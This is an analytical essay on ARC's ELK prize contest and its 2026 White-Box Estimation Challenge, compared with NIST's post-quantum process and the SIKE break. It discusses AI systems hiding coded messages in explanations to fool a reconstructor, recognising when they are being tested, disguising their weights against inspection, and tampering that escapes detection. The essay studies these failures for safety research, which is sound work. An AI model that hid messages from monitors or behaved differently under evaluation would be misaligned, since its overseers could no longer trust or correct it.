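The contest also assumed that ELK was worth solving. The reviewer listed questions that people in Berkeley kept asking, such as how anyone would safely get the powerful predictor. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, later discussed in two posts whether ELK touches the core of the alignment problem. One reply to such criticism was that researchers learn by solving particular challenges, even when none of them settles the whole problem, and shouldn't become too pessimistic about a direction until they see concretely where it gets stuck. According to the same reply, the critics' broad sense of what the hard part is had not yet been tested much against reality or formal reasoning. The contest could not help settle this disagreement, because someone who thought ARC was working on the wrong problem had nothing to enter.

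### What counts as plausible

In a comment on the methodology post, Rohin Shah said he liked Christiano's method but asked how he could tell when a failure story was convincing enough to send him back to designing algorithms. Shah's example was iterated amplification, in which people judge an AI's work with the help of AI assistants and use the result to train better assistants. Critics had said years earlier that this might fail at translating between two languages when each helper knows only one. The story that later made Christiano change course seemed to Shah like a clearer version of the same objection, so he wanted to know what had changed.

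Christiano answered that he had "a pretty low bar" and could probably always have told some story about how iterated amplification fails. He said the choice depended more on what he expected a solution to look like, and he saw no clean line between making big changes to an algorithm and inventing a new one. ARC had to draw a similar line when it decided whether a counterexample was new.

In a longer exchange, Shah wrote a failure story that would count against any training algorithm. The designers overlook some circumstance, and the model learns a rule of thumb that works everywhere else but leads to disaster when that circumstance arises. Nothing in this story contradicts what anyone knows about the world. Christiano said that he starts from roughly that story and then tries to explain why this particular rule would lead to disaster in this particular circumstance. He adds detail step by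 step and drops the story if the details contradict each other. He accepts it after a limited number of steps, since nobody can specify a model's billion parameters one by one. He agreed that this takes discretion. Shah still didn't think he could do it himself, but stressed that he was describing his own abilities, not judging the method.

If an experienced researcher couldn't reproduce Christiano's judgment, most entrants couldn't either. The nine published features made the contest fairer than the method behind it, because entrants could check their ideas against a list without sharing ARC's sense of plausibility. But ARC still relied on that sense when it decided which new assumptions were substantive. This reliance also limits who else can run such a test. A breaker who sets the bar for plausibility too low uses Shah's story to reject everything, while an unimaginative one misses most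 flaws, like the weakest breaker in the table.

### What became of the winning ideas

In May 2026 researchers at Anthropic published a method that closely resembles the most popular winning idea. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. One, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector $h$ from inside a third model and describes it in English. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description $z$ and tries to recover the vector. As *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) sets it out, the verbalizer's reward is

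$$r(h,z) = -\big\lVert h - \hat h(z) \big\rVert^2,$$

where $\hat h(z)$ is the reconstructor's guess and both vectors have length 1. A perfect guess earns 0, and a guess at right angles to the true vector earns −2.

The method has the same structure as the ELK entries, with the verbalizer as reporter and the reconstructor as auxiliary model, but that doesn't mean the contest led to it. Neuronpedia (2026), a platform for studying the insides of AI models, traces the method to earlier work by Pan, Karvonen, Huang and others. Slava Chalnev invented it independently at about the same time.

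The verbalizer writes free text. ARC gave this version only an honorable mention because the reporter can hide a code in its wording. The reward would favour such a code if the reconstructor learned to read it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports the inventors' warning that the objective does not force the descriptions to be faithful. They still found that the descriptions read as plausible interpretations and, by their own measurements, became more informative during training.

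Part of the reason may be how training starts. Both models first learn from activations paired with summaries that Anthropic's Claude wrote of the preceding text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that training was unstable without this step. Afterwards, a penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting from what it learned in this first stage. If the verbalizer had 1,024 equally natural ways to phrase a description and always chose the one that signaled a particular message, the drift would be 10 bits. The penalty therefore discourages a code, but it discourages true information missing from the summaries just as strongly. The contest's winners had tried a different remedy, using short fixed answers and consistency checks.

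Researchers can now test whether the breaker was right about such codes, at least for present models. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* compares the reconstructor trained alongside the verbalizer with an independent one. A private code should help only the reconstructor that learned it, so a large gap between their scores would suggest one. The paper also judges each claim in a description separately, since a good overall score may hide false details. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* asks whether the descriptions are explanations or inventions, and the title of *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* gives a sceptical answer.

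ARC's old difficulty with the word "knows" has also come up again. One researcher discussing the method considered a description claiming that a baking recipe is about dogs. The description is probably not true of the model's computation, but the researcher would not call it false, because nobody could rule out that the model was in some way computing something about dogs. By ARC's standard, this case would be too ambiguous to count as a counterexample.

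*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) avoids some of this ambiguity by testing, among other things, whether the method can recover knowledge that a model conceals. The experimenters know what that knowledge is, so they can grade the answer. In the same paper, autoencoders trained for one model still worked on lightly retrained versions of it, capturing nearly as much of the variation in activations. This weakly supports the idea behind the chain of reporters, that a reporter can follow a gradually changing model. It doesn't address ARC's counterexample, in which a stronger predictor acquires a completely new way of predicting, because light retraining is unlikely to cause that. The result also measures how well the activations are reconstructed, and a dishonest description could allow good reconstruction too.

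*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) more directly develops an idea that won no prize. It starts from the ELK problem and its two reporters, and trains a language model under a range of levels of oversight, telling it which level applies. At deployment, the developers ask for the behaviour that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. The paper cites as encouraging earlier findings that models can estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that researchers can find information about truth inside a model without labelled examples.

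Several ELK entrants had made a similar proposal. ARC objected in 2022 that the model might only learn to imitate a very good evaluator who can still be fooled, and that objection applies here too. Developers can check for this on tasks where they know the right answer but withhold it from training. The objection still stands for tasks where no one knows the answer.

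## Attack in place of proof in cryptography

Cryptographers trust many of their schemes largely because skilled people have spent years trying to break them and failed. Christiano compared his method with theirs in *My research methodology*. Early in modern cryptography, he wrote, researchers told stories about how someone might learn something about a secret, much as he tells stories about how a training algorithm might fail. Those stories gradually became exact definitions, and cryptographers still return to them when they need a new definition.

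Christiano conceded that most of theoretical computer science gets through this informal stage quickly. He attributed this partly to theorists growing less willing to work on things that are hard to formalise. He also thought alignment might not be unusually slow, given how few people were taking his approach.

### How an encryption scheme earns trust

In December 2016 NIST, the US standards agency, began looking for public-key encryption that quantum computers could not break. Teams had until 30 November 2017 to submit designs, and each had to summarise the known attacks on its scheme and estimate how much computation they would take. NIST published the designs, and anyone could attack them. *Status Report on the Fourth Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization* (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2025) describes how the agency narrowed the field over four rounds and made its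 last choice from these designs in March 2025.

The fourth round considered schemes that let two parties agree on a secret key over a public channel. NIST's definition of security for them, IND-CCA2, amounts to a game:

1. A referee creates a private key and a public key, and gives the attacker the public one.
2. The referee uses the public key to make a shared secret and a ciphertext that carries it. A coin flip $b$ decides whether the attacker sees the ciphertext with the real secret or with a random string.
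3. The attacker may ask the referee to open any other ciphertext.
4. The attacker guesses the coin flip. Call the guess $b'$.

The attacker's advantage is

$$\mathrm{Adv} = \left|\Pr[b' = b] - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|.$$

Blind guessing gives an advantage of 0, and an attacker who has worked out the private key gets ½. A scheme is secure if no attacker with a feasible amount of computation can get noticeably above 0.

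In the fourth round NIST encouraged proofs of security but did not require them. Such a proof usually shows only that anyone who breaks the scheme could also solve some mathematical problem that people believe is hard. For example, a candidate called Classic McEliece had a proof that it is secure if an encryption scheme from 1978 is. The proof does not show that the 1978 scheme is secure, and according to Alagic and colleagues, confidence in that scheme comes mostly from its long history of surviving attack.

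That record can lose value even if nobody breaks the scheme. During the fourth round, researchers made significant progress on attacks that exploit the structure of McEliece's codes. The attacks are still far from threatening the proposed key sizes, but Alagic and colleagues think this progress somewhat weakens the case for McEliece as an especially safe choice.

### SIKE, from 2011 to July 2022

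SIKE, another fourth-round candidate, grew out of a 2011 protocol called SIDH. Both use elliptic curves, whose points can be added together, and isogenies, which are maps from one such curve to another that respect the addition. One party, Bob, chooses a secret isogeny $\varphi$ from a public curve $E_0$ to a new curve $E$. If he published only $E$, an attacker would have to find a path between two curves, and nobody knows a fast general way to do that. But the other party needs more information to arrive at the same secret, so Bob also publishes where $\varphi$ sends two known points. His public key is

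$$\big(E,\ \varphi(P_0),\ \varphi(Q_0)\big).$$

*An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2022) exploits the two extra points to check a guess about a small piece of $\varphi$. The attacker joins two elliptic curves into a two-dimensional surface and follows a long chain of maps from one surface to the next. By a theorem Ernst Kani published in 1997, the last surface splits into two elliptic curves again if the guess is correct. A wrong guess almost never produces this split.

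The attacker can therefore find the key a piece at a time, like somebody opening a combination lock that clicks when one wheel is right. The secret in the smallest full-size version of SIKE has 137 digits, each 0, 1 or 2, so there are about $10^{65}$ possible keys. An attacker who guesses two digits at a time has nine options for each pair and finds the right one about halfway through them, so the whole key takes roughly $9 \times 137/4 \approx 308$ tests.

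The table compares the new attack with the best general attack known before it. According to a 2023 conference talk by Castryck and Decru, the earlier attack took about $p^{1/4}$ steps on an ordinary computer, where $p$ is the prime that sets the size of the scheme. The running times are from their first paper and are for a single processor core.

| Size of $p$ | Use | Steps for the older attack | Time for the new attack |
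|---|---|---|---|
| 182 bits | $5,000 challenge | $2^{46}$ | about 4 minutes |
| 217 bits | $50,000 challenge | $2^{54}$ | about 6 minutes |
| 434 bits | NIST security level 1 | $2^{109}$ | about 62 minutes |
| 503 bits | Level 2 | $2^{126}$ | 2 hours 19 minutes |
| 610 bits | Level 3 | $2^{153}$ | 8 hours 15 minutes |
| 751 bits | Level 5 | $2^{188}$ | 20 hours 37 minutes |

Going from the $50,000 challenge to the smallest full-size version multiplies the older attack's work by about 20 million billion and the new attack's running time by ten.

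NIST moved SIKE into the fourth round on 5 July 2022. Castryck and Decru claimed the $50,000 on 22 July and published their paper on 30 July. That evening Doge Protocol (2022) posted the result to NIST's public forum in *Key recovery attack on SIDH*. Fourteen minutes later David Jao, SIKE's principal submitter, called it "legitimate, and very impressive." He mentioned that starting from a randomly generated curve might repair the scheme, but warned that attacks only ever improve. On 10 August another cryptographer told the forum that a two-page paper claimed to break the repaired version as well.

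Other people could check the break by running it. Andrew Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, planned to solve the $50,000 challenge in under five minutes during a talk on 1 August. A week later Giacomo Pope (2022), in *Implementing the Castryck-Decru SIDH Key Recovery Attack in SageMath*, described his version of the code for different software. SIKE's team now tells people not to use SIKE.

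NIST had not yet relied on SIKE. Lily Chen, manager of its cryptography group, told FedScoop that SIKE had seemed promising but needed further study before the agency could trust it. She called the attack a sign that researchers were taking the challenge seriously. The agency also tries to choose schemes that rest on different hard problems, so that one mathematical discovery can't break all of them. Its first standard for key agreement relies on lattice problems, and HQC, which it chose in March 2025, relies on error-correcting codes. Christiano and colleagues wanted to train many reporters with different penalties for a similar reason.

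### Prizes for breaking things

Craig Costello (2021), a member of the SIKE team, wrote a defence of the scheme for the protocol's tenth anniversary and ended it with the SIKE challenges, two deliberately small instances for people to break. By the team's analysis, both had much less than 64 bits of security, meaning that an attacker would need far fewer than $2^{64}$ steps. He urged the designers of other schemes to set similar challenges.

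Microsoft's *SIKE Cryptographic Challenge* offered prize money on 9 June 2021. Aleksei Udovenko and Giuseppe Vitto claimed the $5,000 prize after 80 days. Entrants had to submit a solution whose hash matched a published one, so nobody needed to judge whether an answer was right.

The larger prize went unclaimed for thirteen months, even though SIKE's weakness was there all along. Bruce Schneier's *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (1998) had already argued against treating an unclaimed prize as evidence of security. Companies would offer a large sum to anyone who could break their product, then call it secure when nobody collected. Schneier objected that such contests are generally unfair, that nobody controls the analysis, and that the prizes are rarely good incentives. A sponsor can withhold details that a real attacker would obtain, and no one knows who tried, how hard, or whether they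 all tried the same thing.

He calculated that, at $125 an hour for a competent codebreaker, $10,000 pays for two weeks of work, which is too little even to read through the code. He thought $100,000 might be worth a look and $1 million would start to be interesting. At the same rate, the larger SIKE prize would pay for ten weeks. In a mailing-list reply headed *Re* (1998), a reader added that someone who finds a break may keep it secret, since it could pay better to wait until the product ships and then use the weakness.

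Microsoft's challenge avoided accusations of unfairness because the instances and the code that generated them were public. It was still a poor measure of SIKE's security because it mostly showed what the known attacks could do.

Cracking contests pay people to break ciphers, but in the ELK contest ARC paid people to design strategies and did the breaking itself, so no outsider had a financial reason to attack an entry. If ARC had failed to break one, Schneier's objection about uncontrolled analysis would have applied, because there were only two analysts and they had many other entries to review. Similarly, nobody won ARC's $50,000 award, but that is weak evidence that no solution exists, since most entrants had only a few weeks.

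### NIST's test and ARC's

| | NIST's process | ELK contest |
|---|---|---|
| Who looks for breaks | Anyone | ARC's two researchers |
| Time under attack | Four years and eight months for SIKE | A few weeks |
| What counts as a break | Winning a defined game with feasible computation | A plausible situation in which the reporter answers wrongly although the model knows better |
| How others check it | They run the attack | They follow the argument |
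| After a break | NIST drops the scheme | The prize stands if the break is new |

Cryptography's advantage in numbers is smaller than it looks. SIKE's website, *Supersingular Isogeny Key Encapsulation*, listed eighteen security analyses dated from 2011 to 2021. At least three concern attacks on the physical devices that run the scheme, and several others estimate how much computation the general search takes. Kani's theorem had been in print for fourteen years when SIDH appeared, but for years nobody published a way to use it against the protocol. Jao called the approach "really unexpected" in Tom's Hardware's *Single-Core PC Breaks Post-Quantum Encryption Candidate Algorithm in One Hour* and blamed cryptographers' imperfect command of pure mathematics. A whole field can share a blind spot, and two colleagues who talk every day probably have more blind spots in common.

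Dustin Moody of NIST said in Inside Quantum Technology's *Moody* that the agency had seen no cracks in SIKE's defences until this paper. That slightly overstates how strong the defences had looked, because one of the eighteen analyses, from 2020, describes attacks on variants of SIDH that use the same extra points. But those attacks didn't work on SIKE itself, so under the rules of the process SIKE was unbroken.

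ARC's breaker has a much easier job, because a plausible story is enough to defeat a proposal. Under that rule, someone could have eliminated SIKE in 2017 by saying that a clever mathematician might use the extra points to recover the key. They could have specified which curves and which points without contradicting any known facts. Rejecting SIKE would have been right, but similar stories exist for every candidate that relies on an unproved assumption, including those NIST has made into standards, so NIST would have had nothing left to choose from.

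Under NIST's rule, every entry would have survived, because no breaker in 2022 could have built a predictor and a reporter that showed the failure. ARC's looser rule was probably the only one that could have distinguished between entries, but it leaves no way to settle a disagreement by running an attack. Jao accepted the break of his own scheme within minutes, whereas an ELK entrant who disputed ARC's verdict could only argue.

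### Whether cryptography's record is a reason for pessimism

In a comment on *My research methodology*, Wei Dai, who wrote the Crypto++ software library, asked why the analogy with cryptography didn't make Christiano much more pessimistic about alignment, as it had made Dai. He also asked whether Christiano would want something like security proofs before letting a system become superintelligent, and what he would do if such proofs were unattainable or if nobody could be very confident in their definitions and assumptions.

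Christiano replied that he might become more pessimistic if he went through concrete cases in which people's analyses had been wrong in subtle and surprising ways. His impression was that theorists can usually describe a hypothetical break of a practical system easily, and that the system ships anyway because people don't care much about security. Dai had linked to an article about such systems. Christiano strongly expected that somebody had described attacks on each of them before anyone built it, at least if it had ever had formal scrutiny.

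Christiano suggested SSH, the protocol people use to log in to remote computers, as a test case. Researchers had published a security proof for a theoretical model of it. He asked whether the proof had a gap that mattered in real versions and, if so, whether the gap was already known, or could be found by a layperson or only by an expert. After a quick skim, he guessed that it was already known. He thought nobody expects these proofs to rule out every attack, and asked whether Dai disagreed.

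Asked about proofs, he said he would want them for any key properties that can be proved. He would also want people to attack the trained system with hostile inputs, and to make the training as bad as possible in ways the safety argument still covers.

Christiano also answered that cryptographers have to assume an attacker, while alignment seems to him to be more about not creating one. He wasn't sure how much this difference mattered. It is of limited help for ELK, because the vault's search for plans already works like an attacker on the reporter.

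Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a related objection in the same comments. Christiano had called an AI that turns on its designers a strange failure that it should be possible to avoid. Yudkowsky compared it to a buffer overflow, a common programming error that lets attackers take over a computer, except that nobody can yet show what code without the error would look like. Christiano compared it to a malicious zip file that makes a computer record its owner's keystrokes, which good code should prevent whatever the facts about compression. He agreed that such failures can be the default without extensive countermeasures, and that their strangeness doesn't make them easy to avoid.

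SIKE's collapse the following year supports both sides. It was the kind of subtle and surprising failure Christiano had asked to see, and it came after a decade of expert analysis, which supports Dai. But a suspicious theorist had grounds to worry about the two extra points years earlier. Designers of many other isogeny schemes had avoided publishing such points, and Alagic and colleagues note that the attack does not apply to those schemes. Someone applying Christiano's standard to SIKE would have reconsidered the design long before anyone knew how to break it.

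## Later alignment prizes and how they were judged

In May 2026, ARC opened the White-Box Estimation Challenge, which it runs with AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions. Entrants write algorithms that predict a neural network's average output from its weights. The prizes total at least $150,000. A computer program does most of the judging, and most of the money goes to the algorithms with the smallest error for the amount of computation they use, so entrants don't have to answer counterexamples to win it.

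ARC said its research had changed, and it now thought it could advance some of its central problems by "hill-climbing on well-defined metrics", which means repeatedly changing an algorithm and keeping whatever improves its score. It also wanted to see how far large language models (LLMs) could get on such a problem, and encouraged entrants to use them. It described its earlier prizes as either more pedagogical or less central to its agenda. ELK was central to that agenda in 2022, so ARC presumably counts the ELK contest as pedagogical, which fits its stated aim of helping people learn the problem.

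### From asking a model to calculating its risks

ARC's motive for both contests is to find out whether a highly intelligent system would undermine human control in unusual situations. Running the system on a huge number of test inputs may not reveal this, because the system may recognise that it is being tested. In 2022 ARC hoped that a reporter would pass on what the system knows. It now hopes to calculate the answer from the system's weights.

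An ARC staff member, writing for himself on its website, describes a plan in which developers watch training and record structure as it appears in the network. They use this record to estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe, then train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. They watch training because, if someone had disguised the finished weights well enough, inspecting them would show no more than running the network does. This obfuscation objection helped keep entrants from winning a prize in 2022, and it now shapes ARC's own research.

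ARC wants the estimates to be "mechanistic", a word it can't yet define exactly. Its working rule is never to assume that behaviour nobody has examined resembles the behaviour somebody has. The essay gives an example from number theory. Let $\lambda(i)$ be $+1$ if the number $i$ has an even number of prime factors and $-1$ if it has an odd number, and suppose someone wants the average of $\lambda$ over the numbers up to $2^{30}$, about a billion. They check $m$ of these numbers. A sampler reports the average of the checked values. A mechanistic estimator starts from the guess that the values average zero and are unrelated, so each checked value counts only for itself:

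$$\text{sampler: } \frac{1}{m}\sum_{\text{checked } i}\lambda(i) \qquad\qquad \text{mechanistic: } \frac{1}{2^{30}}\sum_{\text{checked } i}\lambda(i)$$

Suppose 530 of 1,000 checked values are $+1$ and 470 are $-1$. The sampler gives 0.06, and the mechanistic estimator gives 0.00000006. If the values behave like coin flips, the true average is probably around 0.00003 in size, so the mechanistic estimate is much closer.

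If they don't behave like coin flips, the mechanistic estimate could be terrible. The essay accepts this but argues that somebody could then find a better argument and add it to the estimator. One failure can't refute that claim, because its defender can always reply that nobody has found the better argument yet.

ARC is betting on the Matching Sampling Principle, a conjecture that for any network design and any degree of precision, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling, averaged over random networks of that design. ARC's evidence is mainly examples where the principle seems to hold, abstract arguments, and the lack of a compelling counterexample. Counterexamples therefore still influence which problems ARC works on, although they don't decide its prizes.

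### The task and the score

The challenge uses multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights and replaces negative results with zero. With $x$ for the input and $W^{(\ell)}$ for the weights of layer $\ell$, the layers are

$$h^{(0)} = x, \qquad h^{(\ell)} = \max\big(W^{(\ell)}h^{(\ell-1)},\,0\big).$$

In AIcrowd's task, the algorithm receives a network's random weights and estimates the average value of every neuron over inputs drawn independently from the standard normal distribution. Only the estimates for the last layer count towards the score.

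Each neuron in the first layer adds up normally distributed inputs, so the sum is also normal. If the sum has standard deviation $\sigma$, the neuron's average output is exactly $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $0.4\sigma$. From the second layer on, the neurons add up clipped values, so the sums are no longer exactly normal. An algorithm that treats them as normal makes a small error at each layer, and the errors add up.

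ARC's own method, cumulant propagation, tracks more of the distribution's shape. It computes the average of each neuron, how pairs of neurons vary together, and the third cumulants, which describe how lopsided the distribution is. For a layer of 1,024 neurons, a full table of third cumulants would have more than a billion entries.

The score multiplies the mean squared error by a charge for computation. For one network it is

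$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\hat Y_i - Y_i\big)^2 \cdot \max\!\Big(0.1,\ \frac{C}{B}\Big).$$

Here $\hat Y_i$ is the estimate for neuron $i$, $Y_i$ is a reference value that the organisers found by running the network on a very large number of inputs, $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations the algorithm used, and $B$ is the budget. Lower scores are better. If an algorithm exceeds the budget, the grader replaces its estimates with zeros.

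This formula has an unexpected effect on entrants who simply run the network many times. A sampler that makes $N$ runs, each with variance $v$ and cost $c$, has an error of about $v/N$ and uses $cN$ operations. Once it has used a tenth of the budget, its score is

$$\frac{v}{N}\cdot\frac{cN}{B} = \frac{vc}{B},$$

and $N$ drops out. Spending more of the budget doesn't help, so a sampler has to find less variable or cheaper samples.

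The contest began with a warm-up round on 28 May. The table is based on AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) and *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026).

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions close | 31 July 2026 | 17 October 2026 |
| Network | 256 neurons wide, 32 layers deep | 1,024 neurons wide, 16 layers deep |
| Operations allowed per network | 272 billion | 2.2 trillion |
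| Prizes for the best scores | $25,000, $10,000 and $5,000 | $50,000, $20,000 and $10,000 |
| Algorithmic contribution prize | $10,000 | $20,000 |

One run of the Phase 2 network takes about 34 million operations, so the budget would allow roughly 65,000 runs. Smaller awards, typically $500 to $5,000, go to people who help other participants, for example with useful feedback or public write-ups.

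### Results so far

By early October 2026 AIcrowd was still re-evaluating the Phase 1 entries on private networks and had named no winners. A participant said winners would be announced on 15 November. Until then, the public leaderboards and the participants' own posts are the only evidence of how the entries did.

ARC had strongly expected the best algorithms to avoid sampling altogether, but according to AIcrowd, the best-performing methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations on sampling. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a survey of the published methods by a participant called jamesrahenry, points to depth as the cause. One entrant found that the gain from the organisers' own third-cumulant method fell from a factor of 46 at 4 layers to 1.3 at 32.

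The organisers then made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive, which seems to have worked. On 10 September, 504aldo's *Everything we tried* reported a score of $5.4\times10^{-9}$ with a third-cumulant method, about 200 times better than pure sampling. The entry was tenth of 139 on the public leaderboard, and the leader's score was about half as large. ARC's published algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the budget, but 504aldo rearranged it to use a quarter.

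A good mechanistic score in Phase 2 is therefore weak evidence about networks in general, because ARC chose a network shape that suited the approach it favours. But ARC had claimed an advantage only for wide networks and had admitted that its methods break down with depth. It also changed the network for everyone at once, between phases, whereas the ELK rules let it publish a new counterexample while people were still working on their entries.

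### Shortcuts to a good score

In the ELK contest, ARC's breaker repeatedly supposed that a model would find some unintended way to reduce its training loss. The leaderboard score is also a loss, and the organisers expect entrants to find unintended ways to reduce it. ARC warned that the operation-counting program was "definitely hackable", for instance by altering the counts in memory.

In Phase 1, entrants could do some computation outside the counting program, and the grader converted the extra time into operations. The Phase 2 rules prohibit outside computation. Automated checks run on every submission, and a person reviews any that these checks and an AI-assisted review don't settle.

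An entrant could also tune an algorithm to the networks on the public leaderboard. In the forum thread *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, a participant pointed to a submission that used the same number of operations on every private network but a varying number on the public ones. For Phase 2, AIcrowd will run each team's chosen entry on networks that nobody has seen.

The organisers still have to decide what counts as fair. 504aldo had reduced computation with the Strassen method, which multiplies large tables of numbers using fewer multiplications, and asked on 5 September whether this was allowed. The sponsor confirmed on 11 September that it was. The ruling mattered because the last version without the method scored $7.8\times10^{-9}$, about 44% worse. Like ARC's 2022 rulings on whether a counterexample was new, this was a judgment call, but it concerned one technique and could apply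 equally to every entrant.

The score also averages over many random networks, so an algorithm can do badly on some of them and still win. In the ELK contest, one imagined situation was enough to defeat a proposal. Averaging matches the version of the Matching Sampling Principle that ARC is trying to establish, but it falls well short of the worst-case guarantee that the ELK contest required.

### A prize for understanding

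ARC awards the algorithmic contribution prize itself. According to ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), it will go to the method that "most improves our understanding of white-box estimation for random MLPs". ARC is less interested in heavy sampling, finely tuned constants and LLM-optimised code that nobody can explain.

One Phase 1 result shows why a score alone wouldn't be enough. A participant found that the simplest form of propagation, which tracks only neurons' averages and how they vary together, overestimates the final answers by a nearly constant proportion. Multiplying them by 0.992 reduced the error about threefold, matching the third-cumulant method with a five-hundredth of the computation. This does well on the leaderboard, but nobody has derived 0.992 from the equations, so ARC may learn little from it about what goes wrong or whether the same trick would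 work elsewhere.

Entrants for this prize submit a written explanation tied to one graded entry, and may include negative results. They must disclose how they used LLMs and label explanations they haven't checked as guesswork. ARC plans to start with the highest-scoring entries and look for the one in which new mechanistic ideas improved most on previously known methods. At a public meeting in July, the organisers said they expected ARC to review roughly the top ten submissions, possibly more (AIcrowd, *Townhall Summary & Recording*, 2026).

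The challenge comes closest to the ELK rule when a few people at ARC decide whether an idea is new by comparing it with what was already known. They may pay for an idea they wouldn't use as it stands, but a promising idea with a poor score may never reach them. *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* describes a mechanistic entry that scored about $1.65\times10^{-6}$, more than ten times worse than the best published score in the census, and a separate entry meant to compete on score. If ARC reads only the top ten entries, it may not read the mechanistic one. An ELK entrant needed no working code, so ARC could judge a proposal by its idea alone.

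According to the census, score prizes reward entrants for staying silent about their methods, while contribution prizes reward them for publishing. One participant looked at 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than their own, nearly all without any explanation. The most accurate Phase 1 entries had errors roughly a hundred times smaller than those of the best published method, and their makers had published nothing.

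Prize winners will have to release their code under an open-source licence, so participants may not keep their methods private for long. Until then, anyone who explains a method may help their rivals. After 504aldo published the code for an entry, another participant counted thirteen exact copies of it under other people's names. 504aldo, who had not expected to catch the leaders, was pleased.

504aldo's post also listed 25 ideas that hadn't worked, with a measurement for each and usually a reason. Like ARC's list of counterexamples, it can save others from repeating a mistake, but people can test its claims by running code. One entrant changed a single number in 504aldo's program and improved the score by 3.5%, although the list had dismissed similar savings as impossible in practice. Another tested a claim that two quantities deep in the network are nearly proportional, and found that this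 didn't hold in their own program. 504aldo replied that the two of them had measured different quantities, and corrected a mislabelled description.

### When the counterexample rule could work elsewhere

The ELK contest suggests five conditions for judging proposals by whether they survive known counterexamples.

Entrants and judges need a shared toy model detailed enough that both understand a short description of a failure the same way. ARC used Bayes nets for this in ELK. Entrants and judges also need to agree on what counts as a failure, which ARC tried to ensure by accepting only blatant cases.

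A public list of known failures makes clear what counts as new and lets people reject their own weak ideas before submitting them. ARC's list did not cover some problems, such as obfuscated programs, so an entrant could lose to an objection that nobody had published.

Judges must be able to find refutations quickly, or nearly every entry will pass. A panel with only a few weeks to judge SIKE, the key exchange that researchers broke in 2022, would probably have accepted it.

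Finally, the sponsor has to be willing to pay for ideas that don't work. ARC could do this because it was also looking for people to hire, whereas an agency choosing an encryption standard needs a scheme that people can safely use.

| Condition | ELK contest | White-Box score prizes | White-Box contribution prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared toy model | Yes, Bayes nets | Yes, fully specified random networks | Yes, the same networks |
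| Agreed grounds for failure | Mostly, if the failure is blatant | Yes, a larger error for the computation used | No, ARC decides what improves understanding |
| Public list of known failures | Yes, nine features | Not needed, though entrants publish their own | In part, from ARC's paper and entrants' write-ups |
| Quick refutation | Yes, by argument | Yes, by running the entry | Slower, by reading explanations |
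| Payment for broken ideas | Yes | Only if every entry is poor | Possible, if the idea is new and useful |

The challenge fully meets the first condition, so the counterexample rule adds little. Anyone can generate one of its networks and run an algorithm on it, so the organisers can rank all the entries, whereas a counterexample only separates defeated proposals from undefeated ones. The rule is most useful when judges can describe a failure precisely but can't yet produce it, as with tampering that no human can detect.

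ARC's present agenda still includes a problem of that kind. Mechanistic anomaly detection would warn developers when an output looks good for the wrong reasons, such as when a forecast video shows the diamond only because someone has tampered with the camera. In the staff essay, the author concedes that nobody has turned this hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and can't explain how a solution would work. Judges couldn't score entries to a contest on this problem by running them. A contest like the ELK prize would also have to wait until somebody had chosen a toy model, proposed some solutions and broken them, as Christiano and colleagues did before ARC offered any money.

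LLMs could make the fourth condition harder to meet. The 1,405 graded submissions are only those that one participant looked at, and a program graded them all. Two human judges splitting that many ELK proposals would need about eighteen working weeks at an hour per proposal, and an LLM can write a plausible proposal in far less time than a person needs to find its flaw. ARC could ask entrants to submit their own best counterexample with each proposal, as it did for very broad ideas in 2022, but someone would still have to check it.
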